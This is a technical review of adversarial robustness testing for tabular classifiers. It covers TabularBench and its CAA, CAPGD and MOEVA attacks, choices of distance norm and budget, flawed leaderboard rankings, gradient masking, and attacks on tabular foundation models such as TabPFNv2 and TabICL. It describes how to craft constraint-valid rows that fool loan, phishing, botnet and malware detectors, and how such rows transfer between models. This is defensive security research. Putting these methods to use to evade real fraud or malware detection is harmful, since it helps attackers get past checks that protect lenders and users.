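Two more norms are useful for tabular data. L0 counts the columns that change, and L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. The table compares them with L2 and L-infinity for several edits to a row whose columns all range from 0 to 1.

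| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 0.30, loan amount and open accounts each down 0.10 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Income up 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 columns changed by 0.10 each | 25 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One yes/no column flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One category changed (one-hot) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The second and third edits have the same L2 distance, although one is a single large change and the other is 25 small ones. The spread-out edit is five times smaller under L-infinity and five times larger under L1. The right norm depends on the attacker. Someone who has to forge a document for every altered field would care about L0, while someone who fills in an online form can change many fields as easily as one.

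Simonetto and colleagues (2022) describe a convention of using L-infinity for continuous features, L1 for binary features and L2 for a mixture. They use L2 because all their data sets contain both types.

### What it costs to change a category

When a borrower changes the purpose of a loan from "car" to "wedding", two one-hot columns flip, which moves the row by an L2 distance of 1.41. Flipping a single yes/no column moves it by 1. Either change alone exceeds the usual budget of 0.5.

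Standardisation makes flipping a binary value use more of the distance budget. If a share p of the rows has a 1 in a binary column, the column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never above 0.5. A flip therefore moves the row by at least 2 in that column after standardisation, and by about 10 if only 1% of rows have a 1.

So under either method, an attack with ε = 0.5 could not change any category or yes/no feature, and robust accuracy would measure robustness only to changes in numerical features. This would undercut the reason Simonetto and colleagues gave in 2024 for choosing L2, that it suits both numerical and categorical features.

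It is uncertain whether their code works this way. The 2022 paper gives the largest possible distance on the Lending Club loans (LCLD) as 6.86, which is √47, so it counts each of the 47 encoded columns at its full width. The TabularBench reference pages list a scaler among the inputs to CAPGD and CAA, and show that MOEVA passes rows through a replaceable function before it measures distance. They do not specify how the scaler or the function treats encoded columns. A scaler that divided one-hot columns by three would reduce the distance of a category change to 0.47, which is within the budget. To check, one could scale two rows that differ in a single category and measure the distance between them.

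The answer matters for the phishing URL data, where some features record whether a brand name appears in the domain or the path. A phisher can remove a brand name from a path in seconds. It matters even more for the Malware data, where many columns record whether a program imports a particular function. If adding one import counts as a distance of 1, an attack with ε = 0.5 can't add any. This may partly explain why CAA lowers the accuracy of the malware detectors in the benchmark by at most two points. CaFA avoids the problem by leaving categorical features out of the ε budget and counting changed features separately.

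### The budgets in published tests

The two main sets of experiments used very different budgets for the same data. The table lists each budget and its share of the largest possible distance.

| Data set | Largest distance | Budget in 2022 | Budget in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 6.86 | 0.2 (2.9%) | 0.5 (7.3%) |
| CTU-13 | 27.48 | 4.0 (14.6%) | 0.5 (1.8%) |

The loan budget became 2.5 times larger and the botnet budget eight times smaller.

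Simonetto and colleagues chose the 2022 loan budget based on the attacks' success rates. CPGD's success rate stopped rising at a budget of 0.1, and MOEVA's hardly improved beyond 0.2. They chose 0.2 so that both attacks would succeed often enough to show the effect of a defence. This is a sensible way to compare defences, but it does not connect the budget to anything a borrower could do.

On the botnet data, varying the budget between 0.5 and 8 made as little difference to MOEVA as to CPGD. The smaller 2024 budget is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some botnet networks withstood MOEVA in the later tests, and the shorter search is a better explanation.

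The effect of using a single budget for all data sets depends on the number of columns in each. If an attack spreads an L2 distance of 0.5 evenly over the columns, each of the 47 loan columns moves by 0.073, while each of the 756 botnet columns moves by 0.018.

Anyone who calls the attacks in TabularBench directly should set the norm and the budget. CAPGD and CAA default to the L-infinity norm and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which is familiar from image research. For a count that runs from 0 to 20, a change of one unit is 0.05 after scaling to [0, 1], so the attack could not change that count under the default budget.

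### What happens when the budget grows

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA with four budgets on all 20 of their networks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for 12 of them.

| Data set | Network | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | STG | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| URL | VIME | 69.7 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
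| LCLD | RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| CTU-13 | RLN | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 56.1 | 40.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| WiDS | STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The STG phishing detector looks fairly robust at ε = 0.25 but has no robustness at ε = 5. Its lead over VIME shrinks from 11.7 points at the smallest budget to 0.2 points at ε = 1. A curve over several budgets is more informative than a comparison at a single budget, which would not show these changes.

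A low figure at ε = 5 does not always mean the network is at fault. As the 2022 paper points out, with a large enough budget even a genuine row from the other class counts as an adversarial example. If a borrower asks for a much smaller loan, the new application may be less risky, in which case a changed prediction would be correct.

On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rises from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5. A larger budget cannot make a network more robust, because every row within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5. The attack at ε = 5 must therefore be failing on loans where it succeeded at ε = 1. STG's increase is far larger than the variation between runs, which is below one point. Robust accuracy rises between these two budgets for five of the 20 networks, four of them trained on the loan data, though the difference for RLN is negligible.

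If the columns run from 0 to 1, a budget of 5 barely limits changes to the loan data. The 19 immutable features take up at least 19 of the 47 columns, so at most 28 can change. Even if all 28 moved across their whole range, the distance would be √28, or about 5.29.

CAPGD is a more likely cause than MOEVA. On the botnet data, CAPGD had no successes at the standard budget, so CAA's figures there probably come from MOEVA alone. RLN and VIME have the same robust accuracy at ε = 5 as at ε = 1, as expected if MOEVA runs the same search at every budget and a larger budget only lets the final check accept more distant rows. In that case, a larger budget could not make MOEVA less successful.

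CAPGD's steps, by contrast, grow with ε. Its first step is 2ε, so at ε = 5 the step is 10 long, while each column is only 1 wide. Over ten rounds, even the fastest schedule shortens the step only to 0.31, which is still larger than the smallest budget in the table. The attack probably pushes features to the ends of their ranges and never makes the fine adjustments needed to satisfy the loan relations, most of which are non-linear. The random start has a similar problem, because a random point in such a large ball is unlike a real loan in most respects.

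This explanation is an inference from the algorithm. Simonetto and colleagues tested longer CAPGD runs only at ε = 0.5. With 100 rounds at ε = 5, the step could shrink to 0.08. Running that test, and a separate one with ten rounds and a shorter first step, would show whether the number of rounds or the size of the first step is the cause.

Whatever the cause, the attack could easily prevent robust accuracy from rising with ε by starting with the smallest budget, keeping every success and trying larger budgets only on the remaining rows. By this reasoning, the published figures imply that STG's robust accuracy on the loan data is at most 38.5% at ε = 5.

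### Prices instead of distances

The reasons for using L2 are mostly practical. It is well established, its projection is a single multiplication, and results from different attacks are comparable when they use the same scaling. Simonetto and colleagues write that TabularBench can support other distances. For a new distance, MOEVA and the final check need only a function that computes it, which need not be differentiable, while CAPGD also needs a new projection.

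Kireev and colleagues instead consider what a change costs the attacker and what a wrong classification is worth. *Boundary on the Table* gives the general form of such an objective, in which the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

c(δ) − U(f(x + δ), y)

Here c is the cost of the change and U is the benefit from the model's new answer. Suppose a fraudster can buy an old, trusted account for €30 to get a stolen card past the detector. This is worth doing for a purchase of €500 but not for one of €20. Each row then has its own budget in money, and changing a category has a price like any other change. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the prices, which differ between attackers, and results from studies with different price lists are not directly comparable.

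A simpler version gives each column a weight wⱼ and requires

√(w₁²δ₁² + … + wₙ²δₙ²) ≤ ε

If an attack multiplies each column by its weight, the weighted L2 limit becomes the ordinary L2 limit. Scaling the columns therefore already determines how much a change in each one counts toward the limit. Under min-max scaling, moving income across its full range counts as much as moving the number of open accounts across its full range, although a borrower may find one far easier than the other.

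Weights can also depend on how features vary together. Suppose the loan amount and the instalment are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. Under the Mahalanobis distance, a common choice for correlated data, increasing both by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.10, while increasing one by 0.1 and decreasing the other by 0.1 gives 0.45. The second edit uses more than four times as much of the budget because it goes against the correlation.

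Erdemir and colleagues (2021) introduced similar non-uniform budgets to PGD to train networks on more realistic examples. According to Simonetto and colleagues, these budgets limit the direction and size of each change with a matrix built from correlations, masks and Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Simonetto and colleagues object that such limits make rows more plausible without making them fully valid. For example, enforcing the instalment equation would rule out a wrong instalment, whereas a correlation of 0.9 only makes one less likely.

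The attack in *Boundary on the Table* also weights its distance by each feature's estimated contribution to the prediction, so changes to influential features add more to the distance. Because the weights come from the model under attack, the same edit to the same row can have different distances for two models, and a shared ε no longer gives them the same robustness test.

### Would anyone notice?

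A small distance is also supposed to keep an attack hidden from people. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work with a major bank as evidence that staying hidden matters where staff check decisions by hand.

*TabAttackBench* (2025) rates attacks on success and on four measures of how noticeable they are. Sparsity is the number of features changed, and proximity is the distance from the original row. Deviation is how significantly the changed features differ from their original values, and sensitivity is whether the attack altered sensitive features.

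These measures can favour different attacks. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method often changed the same number of features, or nearly so, which is expected because both move every feature with a non-zero gradient. Three attacks without a fixed budget, including Carlini–Wagner and LowProFool, generally moved rows a smaller L2 distance. However, LowProFool failed almost completely in the CAPGD tests. A small change is of no use if it does not fool the model, so the study requires a minimum success rate before it compares how noticeable the attacks are. It also warns against comparing sparsity across data sets, because they have different numbers of features.

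None of these scores measures what people notice. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues gave as one reason for keeping L2 that, according to them, nobody had tested the proposed alternatives against human judgement or compared them with one another. *TabAttackBench* computes its four measures from the data, so it can rank attacks by sparsity or proximity but cannot show which ranking a loan officer would agree with.

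A more basic problem with using distance for this purpose is that a loan officer sees only the submitted application, not the original, and so cannot judge how far the row has moved. An income of €60,000 looks ordinary whether the true figure is €55,000 or €20,000. The officer can notice an odd combination, such as a high income with an entry-level job, but a row with that combination may be only a short distance from the original. A useful experiment would mix altered applications with genuine ones, ask loan officers to pick out the altered ones, and check which distance measure best predicts their answers.

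## TabularBench: which architectures withstand the attacks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) attacks networks of five designs with CAA, which combines CAPGD and MOEVA, under a single L2 budget of 0.5. It shows that networks with similar accuracy on unaltered rows can differ widely in accuracy under attack. On the Lending Club loans (LCLD), all five designs have a clean accuracy between 66% and 70%, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0.0% for RLN to 53.6% for STG.

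These scores cover only the critical class, so a phishing detector that flagged every address would score 100%. Some of the highest-scoring networks come close to doing this. Also counting false alarms changes the ranking and, on the loan and hospital data, suggests that the training method can matter more than the architecture.

### Five designs and their gradients

The five designs use the features of a row in different ways, which could affect how well gradients guide an attack.

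- TabTransformer turns each category into a list of numbers and uses attention to adjust it to the other categories in the row. Its inventors expected this to help with noisy inputs, but noise is random, while an attacker looks for the worst possible change.
- TabNet works in steps and uses attention to choose features at each one. The choice depends on the row, so the gradient at one row may miss a feature that would matter after a change elsewhere.
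- RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, which pushes many weights to almost zero. Gradients pass through the remaining weights as in an ordinary network.
- STG learns a gate for each feature and closes as many gates as it can. A feature behind a fully closed gate has no gradient, but it has no effect on the prediction either, so a closed gate hides no weakness.
- VIME first trains an encoder to find and restore altered values in unlabelled rows, then trains a classifier on the encoder's output. Nothing in this design obviously blocks gradients.

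On ordinary data, the five networks perform almost equally well, with AUCs within two percentage points of one another on each data set. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random critical row above a random row of the other class. XGBoost, a tree-based model, has a slightly higher AUC than all five networks on every data set except the botnet traffic (CTU-13), but the benchmark's robustness results cover only neural networks.

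### How the benchmark trains its networks

The benchmark combines standard or adversarial training with seven training sets: the real rows alone, or the real rows plus synthetic ones from one of six sources. In his thesis, Simonetto counts these combinations as 14 training methods. The detailed results cover 270 networks on four data sets. For the Malware data, the researchers trained only on real rows.

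Three of the sources, WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN, train a network that generates rows against one that is trained to distinguish them from real rows. TVAE learns to compress rows into a short code and generates new rows from such codes. GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which. Cutmix is much simpler. It takes two real rows of the same class and replaces half the features of one with those of the other, which could easily pair one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment.

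The researchers generated 100 synthetic rows for every real one, and each training batch contained equal numbers of both. In adversarial training, they attacked half of the real rows and half of the synthetic rows. They tested only on real rows.

Simonetto and colleagues used plain PGD to generate the training attacks for the networks trained without synthetic data. Plain PGD ignores relation constraints, so many of the altered rows probably violated them. Such training can still help, because a network that resists every change within the budget also resists the valid ones.

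### Results with standard and adversarial training

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after CAA for networks trained without synthetic data.

| Data set | Training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Standard | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| LCLD | Adversarial | 73.9 → 70.3 | 69.5 → 63.0 | 65.5 → 10.4 | 15.6 → 12.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
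| URL | Standard | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| URL | Adversarial | 93.9 → 56.7 | 95.2 → 56.2 | 93.4 → 69.8 | 94.3 → 90.0 | 99.5 → 91.8 |
| WiDS | Standard | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 79.7 → 5.3 |
| WiDS | Adversarial | 77.3 → 65.1 | 78.0 → 66.6 | 72.1 → 52.1 | 62.6 → 45.2 | 98.4 → 58.4 |
| CTU-13 | Standard | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |
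| CTU-13 | Adversarial | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.3 → 97.1 | 95.1 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Malware | Standard | 95 → 94 | 95 → 94 | 95 → 95 | 93 → 93 | 99 → 97 |
| Malware | Adversarial | 95 → 95 | 96 → 96 | 92 → 92 | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |

With standard training, STG has the highest robust accuracy on the loan, phishing and hospital data, and it ties with TabTransformer on the botnet data. With adversarial training, TabTransformer does best on the loan data, TabNet on the phishing and malware data, and RLN on the hospital and botnet data.

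STG probably has the highest robust accuracy on the hospital data (WiDS), at 63.8%. That figure appears in both the detailed results of *TabularBench* and the earlier CAA paper. The main results table in *TabularBench* lists 50.3%, which would put STG behind RLN, but this is probably a copying error, since the neighbouring column lists the same figure for VIME.

Among the largest gains from adversarial training, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the loans rises from 7.9% to 70.3%, and TabNet's on the phishing data (URL) rises from 11.0% to 91.8%. But adversarial training lowers robust accuracy in five of the 25 comparisons, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it improves robustness in all cases. The largest drop is STG's on the loans, from 53.6% to 12.1%.

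### Networks that give almost everyone the same answer

TabNet's results after adversarial training look strange even before the attack. It identifies 98.4% of the patients who die, 0.0% of the bad loans and 0.2% of the botnet traffic. Clean accuracy here means recall, the share of critical rows that the model identifies, so it does not count false alarms.

TabNet has the highest clean accuracy of any network in the WiDS rows above, but its accuracy over all patients in this hospital data is only 10.4%. About 9% of the patients die, so the network must be predicting death for nearly everyone. By these figures, it recognises only about 2% of the survivors, which makes it useless for deciding whom to treat first.

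This network is not even robust. For about 40% of the patients, CAA found valid rows that the network labels "survives", although it gives that label to fewer than 2% of real rows.

On the loans, the same design makes the opposite error and predicts that every borrower will repay. It catches no bad loans, so there is nothing left to attack. Because about 80% of the loans were repaid, its overall accuracy is 79.9%, compared with 65.6% after standard training.

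The loan network's AUC is 0.656, so it still tends to give bad loans higher risk scores than good ones, but all the scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold. The botnet network is a more extreme case, with an AUC of 0.978 and a recall of 0.2%. A different threshold might make both networks useful again, though it would also change their robustness.

The researchers' tuning could not prevent this because they chose settings that maximised the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if every score falls below the threshold.

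These failures are common for TabNet. Of its 40 versions for the loan, hospital and botnet data, only six separate the classes usefully. The other 34 predict the same class for all or most rows.

To explain the failures on the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues compared WGAN's synthetic rows with those from CTGAN and TableGAN, using statistical tests and a detector for unusual data. They found nothing that would explain the problem. The detailed results suggest that the fault lies in how TabNet trains rather than in the synthetic rows. The other four designs work normally with WGAN's rows, and TabNet also fails after adversarial training with no synthetic rows.

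These networks rank high on a leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy. In the June 2024 leaderboard that Simonetto and colleagues reproduce, the first STG network listed for botnet detection has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 1.3%, so only about one in 79 of its alarms is a real botnet. In the detailed results, six botnet detectors have a robust accuracy of 100%, but each misclassifies more than 98% of the traffic.

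### A ranking that counts false alarms

Each network's false alarms can be calculated from its published accuracy and recall. On the phishing data, where half the addresses are harmless, adversarial training has the following effect.

| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Harmless addresses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 6 → 9 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 |
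| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |

The two networks with the highest robust accuracy also raise the most false alarms. TabNet classifies more than half of all harmless addresses as phishing. Much of its improvement therefore comes from labeling more addresses of any kind as phishing. TabTransformer and RLN gain more than 45 points of robust accuracy, while their false alarm rates rise by only two or three points.

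Averaging robust accuracy on the critical class and clean accuracy on the other class counts both kinds of error. Any model that always predicts the same class scores 50. The table shows this average, calculated from the published figures, before and after adversarial training.

| Network | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 52 → 74 | 35 → 63 | 64 → 72 |
| RLN | 53 → 74 | 31 → 62 | 70 → 73 |
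| VIME | 71 → 81 | 33 → 38 | 67 → 67 |
| STG | 74 → 84 | 59 → 53 | 71 → 68 |
| TabNet | 53 → 66 | 33 → 50 | 41 → 30 |

After adversarial training, TabNet drops from first to last on the phishing data, and STG moves into first place. TabTransformer and RLN make solid gains on the loan data. RLN's robust accuracy rises from 0.0% to 63.0%, while the share of good loans it rejects rises only from 37% to 39%.

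An equal average is crude because a bank may lose far more on a bad loan than on a good one it turns down. A better test would set each network's threshold to produce the same rate of false alarms before attacking it, so that moving the threshold alone couldn't raise a score.

### What synthetic rows add

Under standard training, synthetic rows do little to improve the robustness of the networks trained on loan data. RLN's robust accuracy stays below 1% with every source of synthetic rows, and TabTransformer's stays between 4% and 11%.

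Synthetic rows can help a great deal when combined with adversarial training. On the loan data, they raise VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4% with adversarial training alone to 76.8% if CTGAN generates them and 66.1% if TVAE does. TVAE gives the better result once false alarms are counted, because VIME rejects 39% of good loans with TVAE's rows, compared with 53% with CTGAN's and 35% without synthetic rows.

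TVAE also nearly removes the differences between four of the designs on two data sets. On the loan data, TabTransformer, RLN, VIME and STG average 63 or 64 after adversarial training with rows generated by TVAE, compared with 38 to 63 without those rows. On the hospital data, they score between 71 and 73. For these two data sets, a developer who avoids TabNet gains more from a good training method than from choosing among the other four designs. On the phishing data, the four still range from 76 to 81, with STG scoring highest.

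Simonetto and colleagues draw other conclusions about synthetic data, and several of them do not survive a closer look at their detailed results:

- They name CTGAN as the best source for ordinary performance on all data sets, but they judge this by accuracy on the critical class. With standard training, CTGAN's rows lower the AUC for 18 of the 20 combinations of design and data set.
- They report that Cutmix is often the best source, in 7 of 20 cases. With adversarial training, however, it never gives the highest robust accuracy, so the count must use some other criterion.
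- They write that synthetic rows with standard training can beat adversarial training alone, and cite GOGGLE and CTGAN on the phishing data. In the table of robust accuracies, only TabNet does this, with CTGAN or WGAN, and those two detectors flag 60% and 77% of harmless addresses.

Their broader finding, that no source is best for every design and data set, does hold.

### Attacks that ignore the constraints

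The benchmark also tests each network with an attack that ignores relation constraints. On many networks it does much worse than a constrained attack, so the evaluation must be rejecting its invalid rows afterwards. If invalid rows counted as successes, it should do at least as well, because it has more rows to choose from.

The two attacks can rank networks in opposite orders, so a developer who relied on the unconstrained attack could choose the weaker network. With standard training on the phishing data, RLN has 90.1% accuracy under the unconstrained attack and STG has 59.6%, but under CAA RLN's accuracy falls to 10.8% while STG's is 58.0%.

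Simonetto and colleagues measured the correlation between the two kinds of robustness across differently trained networks, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. With standard training, it is about 0.15 on the loans, 0.22 on the botnet data, 0.46 on the phishing data and 0.62 on the hospital data. They conclude that there is no relation, but this is too strong for the phishing and hospital data. On the loans, the unconstrained attack almost never succeeds, so accuracy under that attack is practically the same as clean accuracy and doesn't measure robustness.

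TabularBench also finds that clean and robust accuracy are much more strongly correlated after adversarial training, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.76 on the loan data. Networks that give every row the same answer probably account for part of this. A network that flags every row scores 100% before and after the attack, and one that flags nothing scores 0% both times, so a few such networks can create a strong correlation by themselves. On the botnet data the correlation rounds to 1, which would be hard to explain without them.

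### Signs of gradient masking

TabNet's feature selection and STG's gates could both cause gradient masking, in which gradients don't lead an attack to weaknesses that exist. One check is to compare CAPGD, which follows gradients, with MOEVA, which does not. If MOEVA succeeds on many more rows, the model has weaknesses that CAPGD can't find by following gradients.

Against TabNet on the botnet data, MOEVA succeeds on every row and CAPGD on none. The constraints are the main obstacle for CAPGD, since the packet equations stop it on all five botnet networks, and without them it did find weaknesses in TabNet.

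The phishing data gives a fairer comparison because CAPGD works well there against other networks under the same constraints. Simonetto and colleagues report these robust accuracies after standard training.

| Network | URL: CAPGD | URL: MOEVA | LCLD: CAPGD | LCLD: MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 10.9 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 10.7 |
| RLN | 12.6 | 23.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| VIME | 56.3 | 56.5 | 2.6 | 24.1 |
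| STG | 72.6 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| TabNet | 19.3 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

TabNet shows little sign of gradient masking here, but STG shows signs of it on the phishing data, where its accuracy is 14 points lower under MOEVA than under CAPGD. Running CAPGD for 100 rounds instead of 10 within CAA did not lower STG's robust accuracy, while a longer evolutionary search did. STG's phishing score is therefore partly due to uninformative gradients.

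On the loan data, CAPGD and MOEVA give almost the same result for STG, and BF*, the graph search that CAA leaves out, gives a similar 53.0%. Agreement among three different methods is better evidence that STG is robust at this budget, although all three could have missed some adversarial examples. Among the loan networks where MOEVA does better than CAPGD, TabTransformer has the largest gap, at 16 points. The way it handles categories might explain the gap, but the loan constraints could also hinder CAPGD more on some networks than on others.

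The same check would be most useful after adversarial training, which can mask a network's gradients without removing its weaknesses. The main results for those networks give only CAA's combined score. At least one of them still fails under a large attack budget. At ε = 5, the robust accuracy of the TabNet phishing detector with adversarial training alone falls from 91.8% to 0%.

The benchmark also has no adaptive attacks, which its researchers list as a limitation, and it tests only the L2 distance norm. *TabAttackBench* found that attacks limited by the L-infinity norm succeeded more often than L2 attacks but made more noticeable changes, so a ranking under L2 may not carry over to other attackers.

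### The malware detectors

CAA lowers the accuracy of the malware detectors by at most two points, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. The attack may be too small for the data. MOEVA tries about 10,000 candidates for each program, but the data has 24,222 features, so the search could not test a change to each feature once. The budget of 0.5 may also be too small for the attack to add even one imported function.

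CAPGD can change many features in one step, but the constraints involve most of the features, so such a step can easily violate them. MOEVA succeeded on more than a third of the samples against an earlier malware detector, so a model is not safe from attack just because it works on malware data.

Attacking 1,000 programs took 16 to 67 minutes, depending on the network, while attacking 1,000 rows of any other data set took at most about three minutes. Simonetto and colleagues recommend using the Malware data to test future attacks, which suits it better than ranking today's networks. A first step would be to run MOEVA for much longer with a budget that allows a few added imports, since a malware author can add an unused import without changing what the program does.

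## Tests on tabular foundation models and fraud scoring

Each network in TabularBench is trained on data from a single task, whereas a tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. A bank can give the pretrained model labelled loans as context along with new applications, and the model predicts the new applications' labels without retraining. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) lists fraud detection among the common uses of tabular prediction.

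CAA, which combines CAPGD with the evolutionary search MOEVA, causes two tabular foundation models to misclassify most phishing addresses. Testing with CAPGD alone greatly overstates the robustness of one of them.

### Differentiating through a model with context

A foundation model computes

h(x | X_c, Y_c, θ)

where X_c and Y_c are the context rows and their labels, and θ stands for the weights. With a different context, the same weights produce a different classifier.

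*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how the context affects a model's prediction. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote. In one late layer, it compares the new row with every context row and gives each a weight, and it usually predicts the label with the most weight. Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it averaged its internal representations of each class and chose the class with the nearest average.

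A gradient attack holds the context fixed and differentiates only with respect to the new row. For the vote, let yᵢ be 1 for a phishing row in the context and 0 for a harmless one, and let the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The probability of phishing is then p = Σ aᵢyᵢ. If the weights come from similarity scores sᵢ through the usual softmax function, the slope is

∇p = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − p)∇sᵢ

A context row with almost no weight adds almost nothing to this sum. In TabPFNv2 the largest single weight averages 0.925, so the gradient mostly reflects a few rows. It contains little information about a group of harmless rows further away, although a trial-and-error search could find them.

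Preprocessing is a second obstacle. TabPFN can average predictions from several differently prepared versions of a table, according to its developer, Prior Labs, and an attack has to differentiate through that preparation too. mlr-org's *TabPFN Classification Learner*, an interface to the model, has a setting for differentiable input, which is off by default.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer version with simpler preprocessing, but the model now ranks each value among the context values in its column. A rank changes only when the value passes that of a context row, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The model also receives the scaled value, so gradients are still available, but they don't include the effect of the ranks.

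### CAPGD and CAA against TabPFNv2 and TabICL

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested both models on the phishing (URL), loan (LCLD) and hospital (WiDS) data. The models accept at most 500 features, which ruled out the botnet and malware data. TabPFN-3.5 accepts 6,000, so the botnet data would now fit.

The context held up to 10,000 rows, and the attacker knew the weights and the context. The researchers used one prepared version of the input instead of the usual four, which gave them better control over the attack. They kept TabularBench's settings of a 0.5 budget, ten CAPGD rounds, and 100 MOEVA generations. The table gives percent accuracy on clean rows, under CAPGD, and under CAA. CAPGD cannot attack the two tree-based models because they have no gradients.

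| Model | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 → 47.6 → 25.2 | 59.7 → 22.4 → 9.0 | 70.7 → 49.2 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 96.7 → 82.9 → 20.2 | 59.6 → 18.5 → 10.2 | 75.5 → 38.2 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 97.4 → – → 16.3 | 67.9 → – → 10.3 | 80.4 → – → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 95.9 → – → 48.3 | 64.6 → – → 27.5 | 49.3 → – → 11.0 |
| STG | 93.3 → 71.5 → 56.9 | 66.0 → 56.1 → 52.6 | 77.6 → 64.2 → 63.6 |
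| RLN | 94.4 → 11.5 → 10.6 | 68.1 → 0.2 → 0.0 | 77.5 → 62.1 → 60.9 |

The study's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones holds for the comparison with STG, but not in general. Both foundation models keep more accuracy under CAA than four of the five ordinary networks on the loan data, and than three of the five on the phishing data. They fall behind most of the ordinary networks only on the hospital data, where all but TabNet keep more accuracy.

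CAPGD is clearly a weak attack against TabICL on the phishing data. It leaves 82.9% accuracy, while CAA leaves 20.2%, a gap of 63 points. The gap is at most 15 points for the ordinary networks on the same data. Sharp attention is probably not the main cause, because Biloš and colleagues found it in TabPFNv2, where the gap is smaller, and not in TabICLv2. Preprocessing or numerical problems may be responsible, and the researchers observed that TabPFNv2 was sometimes numerically unstable.

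Robust accuracy can also fall below CAA's figures when the attack runs longer. Raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on the phishing data, but made no meaningful difference on the loan data.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, who introduced CAPGD and CAA, also co-authored this study, so the team was not independent. The study reuses TabularBench's data, constraints and trained networks. It extends the earlier tests to a new kind of model, but an error in the shared constraints or attack code would affect both sets of results.

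### Rows that fool one model and then another

The study also tested each model on rows that CAA had altered to fool the other models. TabICL's accuracy was 17.5% on phishing addresses altered to fool RLN, lower than the 20.3% when CAA attacked TabICL directly. CAPGD accounts for nearly all of CAA's success against RLN, so gradients from a simple network led to valid rows that fool TabICL. CAPGD missed most such rows when it used TabICL's own gradients.

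On the loan data, rows altered to fool VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about the same as direct attacks. An attacker may need only another network trained on similar data, without access to the foundation model's weights or context.

An attacker can also use a foundation model as the stand-in for the target model. On the hospital data, rows that fooled TabICL cut XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%, more than rows from any other source model did. On the loan data, both foundation models were poor stand-ins for XGBoost. Rows from them left it with 33% to 37% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for rows from VIME.

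In another test, the attacker had the same foundation model as the victim but not the exact context. The table gives the victim's accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Victim | A tenth of the context | 10,000 rows from the same training set | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

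Keeping the context secret seems to help a lender considerably against this attacker, but the VIME results show a way around it.

### Replacing context rows with attacked ones

Ordinary adversarial training changes a network's weights. The researchers adapted it to foundation models as adversarial fine-tuning, and also proposed adversarial in-context learning, which changes only the context:

1. Choose which context rows to attack, and divide the context into five parts.
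2. Take the original versions of the chosen rows in one part. Attack them with a budget of 0.3, using the other four parts as context.
3. Put the altered rows into the context with their correct labels.
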